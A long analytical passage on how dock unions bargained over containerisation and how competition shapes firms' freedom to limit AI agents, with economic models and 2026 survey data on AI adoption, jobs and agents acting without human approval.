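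Felixstowe's location also helped it grow. The port faces the Continent, and Britain's trade was shifting towards Western Europe even before the country joined the European Economic Community in 1973. In 1962 a government committee recognised the port's potential but preferred new development in the port of London. Jamieson does not try to separate the effect of geography from that of the dock labour scheme, and nobody can do so from the growth rates alone.

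### What happened to British dockers

The economists Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Upward used a sample of about 1 per cent of the population of England and Wales, followed from 1971 to 2011, to compare dockers with unskilled men of similar age and family circumstances in other work (*Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping*, LSE Business Review, 2017). In 1981 the dockers were more likely to have a job than the men they were matched with. Even after the government abolished the scheme in 1989, the two groups fared about equally.

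This is less encouraging than it sounds, because unskilled men in general did very badly in Britain from the 1970s. Most of the dock jobs also disappeared. A reader's comment on the LSE page cites a 1988 source for a fall in registered dockers from 60,000 to under 10,000 in about 20 years. Districts with major ports had more employment than other districts in 1971, significantly less 20 years later, and still less after 40. The scheme helped men who were already dockers, but did much less for the towns or for sons who might have followed their fathers onto the docks.

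### The West Coast sells its work rules

The dockers' union on the American West Coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), made a deal with the employers, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), in October 1960, before containers had taken over. Regular container services did not cross the Atlantic until six years later. PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out what each side gave the other.

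The employers got:

- the right to change working methods and use labour-saving devices;
- freedom from hiring "unnecessary men", with a basic crew of about nine for general cargo and extra men when the crew handled it by hand;
- an end to "multiple handling", in which dockers unpacked and repacked goods that had arrived ready to load;
- the last word on crew sizes for new methods until an arbitrator ruled.

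The dockers got:

- a fund made up of $1.5 million already collected and $5 million a year for five and a half years, or $29 million in all;
- a guaranteed number of hours' pay a week if the new methods reduced their work;
- other benefits, including provision for early retirement;
- a ban on "speed-up", meaning a heavier load on the individual worker.

Most of the limits on the guarantee affected the dockers. It covered only fully registered men and did not apply if hours fell because trade was slack. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. A stoppage in breach of the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

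The agreement also applied to every port on the coast, and the parties had to approve any local deal at coast level. In the container age, as Postrel notes in *The Container That Changed the World*, Seattle can take business from Oakland. A shipping line that moved from Oakland to Seattle to escape the ILWU's terms would have found the same terms there.

The two sides dropped the pay guarantee when they renewed the agreement in 1966. Dockers won a new one in 1972 in the settlement of a long strike, and it now covers up to 40 hours a week, according to PMA. PMA's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts full-time registered members' average earnings in 2024 at $243,000, although employers who negotiate with a union have a reason to publicise its members' high pay. In exchange, employers kept the right to mechanise. During a dispute over one terminal, PMA (2019) told the Port of Los Angeles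 that recent contracts had allowed automation.

### The East Coast guarantee

Dockers from Maine to Texas belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which fought longer and struck more often. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) records the ILA's bargaining year by year.

In 1958 New York dockers refused to handle containers that outsiders had packed. They relented when employers assured an arbitrator that no one would lose work during the existing contract. Some 70,000 men went on strike in 1959, but the two sides still could not agree on containers. In November 1960 arbitrators ordered New York's employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 on every ton of container cargo to compensate for lost work.

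The next dispute was over crew size, which was 20 men in New York. In 1962 employers asked for crews of 8 to 16. The union said it would discuss cuts only in return for a guaranteed annual income, and the 1965 contract included both the cuts and the guarantee. Crews fell to 18 men in 1966 and 17 in 1967, and eligible dockers were guaranteed 1,600 hours of work or pay a year, equal to 40 weeks of 40 hours. After another strike, the 1969 contract raised the guarantee in New York to 2,080 hours, a full year's pay with or without work.

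Packing was the harder problem, because dockers lost the job of stowing cargo whenever somebody filled the container in an inland warehouse. The 1969 settlement gave dockers the right to unpack and repack a container at the pier if anyone but the cargo owner's staff had packed it within 50 miles of the port. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *National Labor Relations Board v. ILA* reports that an employer could avoid this by paying $1,000 into a union welfare fund, and that the US Supreme Court declined to overturn the rules in 1980.

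The 50-mile rule was expensive to defend and applied to only a fifth of the port's container traffic, by the estimate in Levinson's longer article, *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006). Factories that packed their own containers were exempt, as were warehouses more than 50 miles from the port.

The ILA's ports were also less united than the ILWU's. Each port signed its own contract, and employers outside New York said they could not afford New York's guarantee. After 1969 the guarantee was 2,080 hours in New York and Boston, 1,800 in Philadelphia and Baltimore, and 1,600 rising to 1,700 in Hampton Roads, Virginia. In December 1968 the union turned down an offer with the full guarantee for New York, chiefly because freight companies in other ports could still have sent their cargo through New York, leaving dockers in those ports with less work. The union accepted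 only after employers changed the container clause to protect the other ports.

### Full automation is off the table until 2030

The same union went on strike again in October 2024, partly over cranes that need few or no operators. About 45,000 dockers walked out for three days, at 36 ports by the law firm Husch Blackwell's count (2025). They returned to work after employers offered a 62 per cent rise over six years, taking the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, but the truce depended on reaching a deal on automation by 15 January. Port operators argued that American ports were falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore.

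Both sides made concessions. Employers got more freedom to introduce new technology but would have to hire new workers when they did, a person familiar with the talks told Fortune (2025). The contract rules out fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", according to Supply Chain Dive (2025). USMX's *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025), which the employers' alliance signed with the union, also requires employers to train union members on new equipment. Nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved the contract, which runs to 30 September 2030, according to the ILA's ratification statement (2025).

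The definition matters as much as the ban, which covers only equipment devoid of human interaction. A crane that stacks containers by itself while a person in an office steers the last few feet is not banned, and on a literal reading a yard where one person watches ten such cranes is not banned either. The contract therefore leaves open to negotiation most of the automation that terminals are likely to want, and the rule about hiring may protect more jobs than the ban does. The insurer's rule that a person must sign every refused claim has the same weakness if nobody limits how many refusals one person signs.

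In late 2026, automation is reaching work that the container had left to people. Dockers still climb among the stacks on a ship's deck to fasten the boxes down with rods, a dangerous job called lashing. *On the lash* (Davison, 2026) describes mechanical, hydraulic and structural systems that can replace it. Because lashing is dangerous, a union will find these systems harder to oppose than a crane that only saves wages. Australian dockers are meanwhile resisting both automation and AI, according to *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (The Maritime Executive).

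### Did it matter where the cargo could go?

On one reading of these cases, refusal failed where cargo could move elsewhere, but dockers could bargain over terms where one union covered a whole coast. The four tests of choice support most of this reading.

Break-bulk was a workable alternative to containers, since ships had traded that way for centuries, but a port that kept to it could rarely survive. Of the ten largest American ports in 1955, only Manhattan and Newport News, Virginia, never adopted containers, and Manhattan no longer handles freight. The Tilbury ban changed the result for one berth for about a year, but it failed the fourth test when the ships came back.

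The bargains over terms did better, because they changed what happened to the men on the register. Employers could afford them because a method that moved 30 tons an hour instead of 1.7 left a lot of money to share. The first West Coast pay guarantee lapsed after less than six years, but the one that replaced it in 1972 is still in force. The bargains did not keep the number of jobs up, and nobody on either coast seriously expected them to.

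However, dockers mostly refused containers in order to bargain, so this reading is wrong to treat refusing and bargaining as alternatives. The New York royalty followed a refusal to handle containers, and dockers used the Tilbury ban to press employers over pay and conditions. Short refusals worked as threats, though permanent ones would have failed.

Covering the coast was also not enough to keep all the dockers' work. New York City lost cargo to New Jersey, across the harbour, but the ILA worked there too and could follow it. Packing, however, moved to inland warehouses, where the union had few members, and the 50-mile rule recovered only a little of it. In Britain, a law protected dockers but did not cover Felixstowe, so shipping lines could go there. Dockers had power because a ship has to be unloaded at a dock, and on the American coasts one union worked nearly all the docks. Claims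 handlers have no such advantage, because an insurer can have claims processed in any building with an internet connection, and customers can change insurers without moving.

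## Does competition leave a firm free to limit its use of AI agents?

Because customers can easily leave, an insurer's freedom to keep people deciding claims depends on how much competition hurts a firm whose costs are higher than its rivals'. Dafoe's argument that competition narrows the paths open to societies and Mechanize's prediction that companies slow to recognise automation will struggle both rely on this effect. Economists have measured it in many industries, but hardly at all yet for AI agents.

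### Some profit is enough

Competitive selection is the process by which rivals with lower costs or better products replace firms that lack them. In the classic account, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that managers can't aim at maximum profit in any useful sense, because each decision could turn out in many ways and nobody knows which. Selection happens anyway, because firms that make some profit survive and firms that keep losing money disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

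Alchian imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, because drivers on the other roads will run out of petrol. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the traffic would be there instead, even if every driver took the same route as before. Similarly, if agents become much cheaper, an insurer's way of handling claims could become unprofitable even if the company changed nothing.

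In Alchian's account, a firm's success depends on its position relative to its actual competitors. The prize in a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". Our insurer must keep up with the companies its customers could switch to, and those companies may be doing far less than the technology allows.

Survival is also poor evidence of good judgement. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company that prospered may likewise have been lucky, whether it automated everything or refused to.

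### How long inefficient firms last

Firms in the same industry have different costs, which they would not if competition quickly and strictly weeded out high-cost firms. According to Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th from the same measured labour, capital and materials. In China and India the ratio is more than five. Bloom and Van Reenen (2010), in *Why do Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries?*, put the American gap in output per employee at four to one, and differences in equipment and other inputs explain only half of it.

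Competition does act on the least productive plants, but it takes years, and other plants fall behind in the meantime. From one year to the next, a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity lead or deficit. If that rate held, a plant 20 per cent behind the average would, after five years, still be about 7 per cent behind at the higher figure and under 2 per cent behind at the lower one. Less productive plants are also more likely to close, a result that Syverson describes as almost the same in every country, period and industry.

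Researchers usually measure output by revenue, so a firm whose customers pay more looks more productive even if it is no more efficient. The distinction between higher prices and greater efficiency hardly matters for survival, because profit depends on price as well as cost. Research that Syverson cites found that differences in demand were extremely important in explaining which plants survived. An insurer with higher costs may make up the difference if enough customers will pay more to have a person answer the phone.

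Many firms have also stayed in business without adopting well-known improvements that were available to them. In a 2007 study that Syverson describes, Bloom and Van Reenen's team telephoned managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in America, Britain, France and Germany and scored 18 management practices without telling the managers. Many of the practices they rated as good were standard advice from management consultants. A firm three-quarters of the way up the ranking was 3.2 to 7.5 per cent more productive than one a quarter of the way up.

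### What makes the pressure strong

The most obvious factor is the size of the cost gap, since customers will leave over an extra $60 on a policy but hardly notice an extra $2.

The pressure also depends on how easily customers can switch. Ready-mixed concrete varies little between plants but is expensive to transport, so builders can only buy from plants nearby. Syverson found that where there was more construction, and so more plants close together, the worst plants were more productive, the average was higher and the range was narrower. Builders in those areas could more easily switch if they disliked a plant's price. PYMNTS reported that some customers now send AI agents to compare insurance premiums, which could put every insurer under similar pressure.

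A firm's freedom also depends on how quickly new competitors arrive. Productivity growth in American retailing came almost entirely from national chains opening stores while less efficient single-store firms closed, rather than from existing shops changing their practices. Where entry is difficult, poor practice can last a long time. From 1934 a law shielded American sugar refiners from imports and paid farmers in a way that rewarded oversized beets. By the time Congress repealed it 40 years later, the sugar refined from a ton of beets had fallen from 310 pounds to 240.

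Minnesota's iron mines survived sudden competition by changing the terms of work. Transport costs had protected them, and for decades they produced about two tons of ore per worker-hour. Around 1980, Brazilian ore reached the Great Lakes at a similar price. By 1985 the mines produced four tons per worker-hour, mostly because new contracts loosened the rules on which worker could do which task. Similarly, an insurer that promises its claims handlers generous terms may keep the promise easily while rivals are slow to adopt AI agents, but those terms may be the first thing its board wants to renegotiate when rivals speed up.

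### What AI agents may change

AI agents could make selection faster or harsher than it was in the concrete or sugar industries. People usually point to four pressures, each of which combines an established fact with a guess.

A company whose agent can settle one claim can run a thousand copies and pay only for the computing. Adopters may therefore drive out other firms faster, but this is a conjecture, and the data so far are mixed. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) used job advertisements that ask for AI skills as a sign of adoption. Between 2010 and 2018, when an industry's AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more than other industries', its top firm's share of sales rose about eight percentage points more. They found no such link between 2019 and 2025.

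Their explanation is that at first only large firms could afford the fixed cost of adopting AI, and later smaller rivals adopted it and won customers back. In their model, concentration starts to fall once about 15 per cent of firms use AI, and they estimate that about 18 per cent of American firms now do. The paper is an unfinished draft, and hiring people with AI skills is not the same as deploying agents. But if they are right, a firm that waits a few years doesn't permanently lose its market position.

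**Agents work faster than people can check.** If an agent decides 2,000 claims a day and each decision takes 24 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 100 handlers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that competition will push firms to stop checking. The cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of computing, but checking the result takes human time, which limits how far the cost of checking can fall. Firms can therefore afford to check a shrinking share of the work. Eventually, they argue, each firm gains by deploying agents unchecked, because others bear part of the risk.

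This is theory, without data on what firms do. It also applies much more to some work than to other work, depending on how easily people can check the result. A claims handler can compare a plumber's invoice with photographs in a few minutes, but a bad settlement for a back injury may not come to light for years. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely used AI products were in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge the result in seconds.

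Many insurers' agents already run on models from the same few developers. How this affects a firm's freedom to limit its use of agents is conjecture, and the effect could go either way. A firm can't gain a long lead from a model that anyone can rent, so adopting later may do a cautious firm little harm. But suppliers can also sell the same cost reduction to all its competitors in the same month, which would leave it the only firm without that reduction sooner than its managers expected.

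**Investors may reward visible adoption.** Executives do advertise it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The announcement doesn't show whether investors rewarded the cuts or whether AI now does the work of the people who left. Without evidence of both, investor pressure to adopt AI is a conjecture, though managers may still feel it.

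### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk (University of Pennsylvania) and Tsoukalas (Boston University) ask why firms would keep replacing workers with AI if the layoffs eventually made them lose their customers. In their mathematical model, every manager foresees this loss and automates anyway.

A number of identical firms, N, sell the same product at the same price. Each chooses what share of its tasks to automate, and each automated task costs one worker their job. Three quantities determine the choice:

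- **s**, the saving on each automated task, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI;
- **l**, the spending that the firms' industry loses for each job that disappears, which is the wage times the share of income that workers spend in the industry times the share of lost income that nothing replaces;
- **k**, the friction, meaning how quickly it gets harder to hand over further tasks. After a firm has automated a share *a* of its work, handing over the next task costs k times *a*.

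The lost spending falls equally on all N firms, so each firm bears only l/N of the damage from its own layoffs. It keeps automating until the saving on the next task, less its own share of the damage, equals the cost of handing that task over, which happens at (s − l/N)/k. If the firms decided together, they would count all of the damage and stop at (s − l)/k, where their joint profit is highest.

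Suppose that AI costs 0.3 of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of lost income, and the friction k equals the wage. Then s is 0.7 of the wage and l is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. A firm with no competitors automates 35 per cent of its tasks. Each firm automates 52.5 per cent if there are two firms, 65 per cent if there are seven, and 70 per cent if there are very many. That last figure is twice the level that would be best for the firms jointly.

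Foreseeing its rivals' layoffs doesn't change a firm's best choice. Those layoffs reduce its sales, but they don't change what it saves by automating its next task. A promise among competitors to hold back is therefore weak, because each gains by breaking it.

With the same numbers, the model's profit formula gives how much a firm loses if it holds back while its competitors do not. The table assumes a market with very many firms and shows each amount as a percentage of a firm's original wage bill.

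| What the firms do | Wages saved, less the cost of handing work over | Sales lost | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stop at 35% | 18.4 | 12.3 | +6.1 |
| All go to 70% | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 |
| One stops at 35%, the rest go to 70% | 18.4 | 24.5 | −6.1 |

If every firm automates 70 per cent of the work, their profits are unchanged and workers as a group lose 49 per cent of their income. If every firm stops at 35 per cent, profits rise and workers lose about half as much. A firm that holds back alone gives up an amount equal to about 6 per cent of its original wage bill.

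For a firm with 400 staff on $50,000 each, limiting its use of agents would cut profit by about $1.2 million a year. By Alchian's standard, the firm survives if it still makes a profit. One that made $2 million before would still make nearly $800,000, while one that made $1 million would lose money. If wages are 30 per cent of revenue, the lost profit is about 1.8 per cent of revenue, which is less than the productivity gap that Bloom and Van Reenen found between well-managed and poorly managed firms. On these numbers, restraint is expensive, but a well-run firm could afford it and still match a badly run rival that automates twice as much.

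### How far to trust the model

In the basic model behind the 6 per cent figure, every firm sells the same amount and none loses customers, which makes restraint look cheap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas drop this assumption by letting an agent produce more than the worker it replaces. Each firm then has a further reason to automate, because extra output takes sales from rivals, but the gains cancel out when all firms do it. Suppose an agent produces 20 per cent more than a worker. Rivals that automate 70 per cent of their tasks then produce 14 per cent more than before, and a firm that stops at 35 per cent produces 7 per cent more. At a common price, that firm's revenue is about 6 per cent below its rivals', which is a bigger loss than 6 per cent of its wage bill.

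They relax other assumptions too, and the excess automation survives each time:

- **Wages.** The basic model fixes them. If layoffs push wages down, the saving from AI shrinks, and it takes more competitors before automation pays. Firms still automate more than is jointly best.
- **The number of firms.** If new firms can enter, the market usually becomes more crowded and the excess tends to grow.
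- **Owners' spending.** At first, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spend half, two competing firms each automate 46.7 per cent of their tasks instead of 52.5 per cent, but firms in a crowded market still automate 70 per cent.

They do not relax the assumption of a single industry, which matters more for an insurer than any of these. Few people spend half their income on one industry's products. If claims handlers spend 3 per cent of their income on home and car insurance, l falls from 0.35 of the wage to 0.021, and an insurer with no competitors would automate 67.9 per cent of its tasks, only slightly less than the 70 per cent in a crowded market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that assuming a single industry understates the problem, because dismissed handlers also buy less from grocers and garages. This is true of the economy as a whole, but it means insurers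 would gain almost nothing from agreeing among themselves to automate less, since most of the spending they would protect goes to other industries.

In the most extreme version of the trap, all firms replace everyone and all end up poorer. This can happen only if the spending lost with each job exceeds the saving from automating it. In the worked example the saving is twice the loss, so the condition is not met. If the friction of installing agents falls from the whole wage to 0.35 of it, complete automation becomes the most profitable choice for the firms jointly as well as separately. As agents get easier to install, owners may therefore lose their reason for restraint, leaving only the workers' interest. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also show that any planner who gave weight to that interest would automate less.

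Their calculation also leaves out the gain to buyers. In the basic model, firms produce as much as before and the price falls when spending does, so customers who keep their jobs get the same goods for less. The model counts this only as lost revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede the point when they discuss more productive AI, where their monetary measure understates the value of cheaper goods.

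They also claim that a fuller model would show a larger problem. This contradicts their own expectation that dismissed workers will retrain and find new occupations over time, which would shrink the lost spending. They do not claim to have observed the trap. The sign of it would be profits falling while firms lay off large numbers of people, and they say that job losses have not reached that scale.

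In the model, a policy affects how much firms automate only if it changes their gain from automating one more task. A universal basic income and a tax on profits leave that gain alone, so firms automate just as much. If half the firms in a crowded market formed a coalition, they would stop after automating 52.5 per cent of their tasks, but each could secretly automate more. Replacing more of the lost income narrows the gap, and the dockers' pay guarantees did this, among other things. Only a tax on each automated task closes it in the basic model. In the example the right tax is 35 per cent of the wage, or $17,500 a year for a $50,000 job, but firms might avoid it by moving the work abroad.

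### Can a restricted agent survive among unrestricted ones?

A firm can limit how its agent treats other people, as well as how many jobs it takes over. For example, it might use an agent that never bluffs in a negotiation. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would favour unrestricted AI, because such AI can behave well when that is profitable and badly when that is more profitable. Ao and Wu (2026) reached a similar conclusion with an unexpected argument in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*.

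In the model, strangers meet in pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. With the illustrative payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two cheats get 1 each, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who take extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but cheat if they expect others to. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. Before each meeting, both people choose an AI agent to act for them, either one that can only cooperate or one that can also cheat, and each sees which kind the other has chosen.

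Without the restricted agent, cooperation requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. If only 40 per cent are, everybody cheats and gets 1. When the restricted agent becomes available in that case, 70 per cent of the conditional cooperators adopt it, because adopting it proves that they will cooperate and leads other conditional cooperators to cooperate too. By the model's formulas, conditional cooperators then receive 1.31 on average, and selfish people, who cheat everyone who uses a restricted agent, receive 2.12.

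Everyone is better off at first, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher payoff becomes more common over time, as in biological evolution. When conditional cooperators fall to 25 per cent, only 40 per cent of them still use the restricted agent, and when they fall to one in six, none do. Everyone cheats again, with far fewer conditional cooperators left than at the start. The restricted agent disappears because the cooperation it produced gave cheats somebody to exploit.

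Small imperfections don't prevent the decline in cooperation. If people sometimes can't see which agent the other side is using, adoption stops earlier and more cooperators remain. If the restriction occasionally fails, people keep using the agent for longer and the number of cooperators falls further.

Ao and Wu found that restraint can last if people are able to refuse a deal after seeing the other side's agent. There is then a stable outcome in which everybody uses a restricted agent and turns away anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people go along, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone gets a payoff of 3, and cooperators stop declining in number. However, the same rules also permit outcomes in which cheats keep their advantage, so the right to refuse doesn't guarantee lasting restraint.

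Insurers that set conditions for letting customers' AI agents into their sales channels already have something like this right, since they can turn away an agent that doesn't meet them. They also deal regularly with the same repair firms and can drop one that cheats, whereas people in the model meet once and have no reputation. The model therefore fits one-off dealings between strangers' agents better than most of an insurer's business. It also doesn't cover an agent whose only limit is that it needs a person's approval, because such an agent could bargain as hard as any other.

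### When holding back pays

A firm can more easily limit its use of AI agents if adopters keep part of their savings as profit, because they then don't undercut it by the full amount. In both periods that Firooz and colleagues studied, industries with faster growth in AI hiring also had faster growth in markups, the margin between sales and the direct cost of what firms sell. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company that replaces staff with software may move the expense from direct costs to overheads, which would raise its measured markup without any extra profit.

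New methods also tend to cost money before they save any. Syverson describes a model by the economists Thomas Holmes, David Levine and James Schmitz in which adoption temporarily raises a firm's costs, as staff retrain and engineers fix problems. A firm that waits has lower costs than its rivals during this period. It can later rent the same AI models, perhaps after others have paid to find the faults. This gives the firm a reason to delay, but only until its rivals' agents work.

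A firm would gain a more lasting advantage by making its limits on AI agents something customers pay for. Catalini and colleagues think that as AI makes ordinary output cheap, the ability to check that output and take responsibility for it will become scarce, and checking will increasingly be the asset a company's competitors find hardest to copy. An insurer with experienced reviewers and good records could offer businesses a guarantee that a careless competitor couldn't safely match. It would then earn money from the 24 minutes per claim that its finance department wanted to cut. For this to work, customers must be able to tell careful checking from a routine sign-off, and be willing to pay for the difference before something goes wrong.

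## How far do firms differ in what they let AI agents do?

If competition dictated how companies use AI agents, insurers of similar size that sell similar policies would soon let their agents do much the same things. Surveys from 2026 show that companies differ a good deal. But the largest surveys count any use of AI, so a firm whose staff edit emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent pays claims. The evidence on agents comes from smaller surveys, mostly by companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

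### How many firms use AI

The largest American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026), a software developer, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Number of staff | Share of firms using AI |
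|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

The Bureau has changed its question twice, so older figures are hard to compare with these. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", so an insurer that used AI only to write advertisements could fairly say no. It then asked about AI use in any business function. About 12 per cent of the largest firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the new one by February 2026. Much of that increase must come from the wording.

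In October 2026, as an executive order required, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its survey with "Super Intelligence or SI", and explained in brackets that this meant AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from a consultancy that republishes the Census figures, shows that 24.6 per cent of all firms reported using AI in the last survey with the old wording. The next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent. The share had moved by more than these changes between surveys the previous winter, so the new wording doesn't seem to have confused many people. In November 2025 the share was 17.3 per cent.

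Other researchers report much higher AI use than the Census Bureau does. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI. The Census figure for the same months was about 18 per cent. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of American workers were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the share of businesses using AI at 46.6 per cent. Ramp, which supplies company payment cards, bases its figure on its customers' spending, and those customers may be keener on new software than most businesses.

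These numbers measure different things. An executive who has seen a colleague draft a letter with a chatbot may say that the firm uses AI, while the owner of a small plumbing company who last tried it a month ago should answer no to the Census Bureau. Claims that "most firms" or "a quarter of firms" have adopted AI need to include how the researchers counted.

The closest available comparison of similar firms is *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), by Census Bureau economists. It uses extra survey questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Use was highest among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, but even among them only 50 to 60 per cent reported using AI in a business function.

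Differences between finance firms may not show that they have much freedom, because "finance" covers banks, insurers and brokers, which do not compete directly with each other. The person who answers the survey for a company with 10,000 staff may not know what every department does. About 90 per cent of the businesses the Bureau approached didn't answer, and nobody knows whether they use AI more or less than those that did.

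Firms that use AI also differ in how much they do with it, though most do little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of firms using AI had put it into three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*, using the same survey, that 64 per cent of adopters made no changes to their business to use AI.

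### What firms report about jobs

Almost all firms that use AI say it has not changed how many people they employ. According to Tabarrok, 95.7 per cent of them reported in the winter of 2025–26 that there had been no change over the previous six months, while 2.3 per cent reported an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6 per cent reported no change.

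In these firms, AI mostly helps people with their tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 per cent of users relied on it only for that purpose, while Tabarrok reports that AI supplemented an employee's work for 44 per cent. The two figures are probably shares of different groups, because the first seems to leave out firms that reported no effect on tasks, which would be about half of users.

About 10 per cent of firms using AI said it had performed a task that an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share that said AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 per cent in two years. Even after this rise, firms reporting a large number of tasks made up fewer than two in a thousand American firms.

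The executives in the four-country survey gave similar answers. More than 90 per cent said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent said the same about productivity. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent on average and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to add jobs at their firms.

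Firms can reduce employment without dismissing anyone, and a survey about changes in staff numbers may miss this. Suppose an insurer planned to grow from 400 claims handlers to 420 but stays at 400 because it now has an AI claims agent. Its managers would probably tick "no change". Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found this pattern in 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Because all 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, the interviews show what can happen at firms that have adopted AI but are weak evidence of how common it is.

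National figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

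They also warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. White-collar employment had already started to fall by September 2023, when the Census Bureau first asked about AI and found that only 3.7 per cent of businesses were using it to produce goods or services. AI is therefore very unlikely to have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

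The evidence on young workers is somewhat better, because researchers can compare those in more and less affected fields. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the wider economy it hardly changed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, looks at new graduates whose subjects lead to the work most exposed to AI. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Some of the industries that use AI most may also have hired too many people during the pandemic, and neither comparison fully rules out that explanation.

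How a firm uses AI seems to matter for jobs. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that put AI into more functions, and invested more in their operations to do so, were more likely to report cutting jobs. After accounting for this, they found no significant link between job cuts and individual workers using AI for their own tasks. This could mean that reorganising around AI leads to job cuts while giving workers a chatbot does not. But firms that already intended to cut staff might also spend more on automation, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

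### What agents may do without approval

In several surveys published in late 2026, companies reported how much their AI does without a person's approval, and the answers run from 10 per cent to well over half. TCS (2026), an Indian company that sells IT and AI services, announced the lowest figure. EY, an accountancy and consulting firm that advises companies on controlling AI, commissioned a survey with the research firm Oxford Economics (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). The research firm Vanson Bourne ran a third, apparently for the consultancy Avanade (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026). VentureBeat, a technology news site, polled its own readers and panel members (Plumb, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, 2026).

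| Survey | Who answered | What the organisation allows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 1,333 leaders at companies with revenue above $500 million | Agents carry out decisions unapproved across several functions | 10% |
| EY, in EconoTimes | 1,754 business and government leaders | Agents sign and carry out contracts | 19% |
| EY, in EconoTimes | The same | Agents start financial transactions | 21% |
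| EY, in EconoTimes | The same | Agents make or approve material decisions | 41% |
| VentureBeat, in Plumb | Those of 140 respondents whose organisations deploy agents | Agents make some low-risk changes to live systems without human review | 32% |
| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes | 54–59%, by type of AI |

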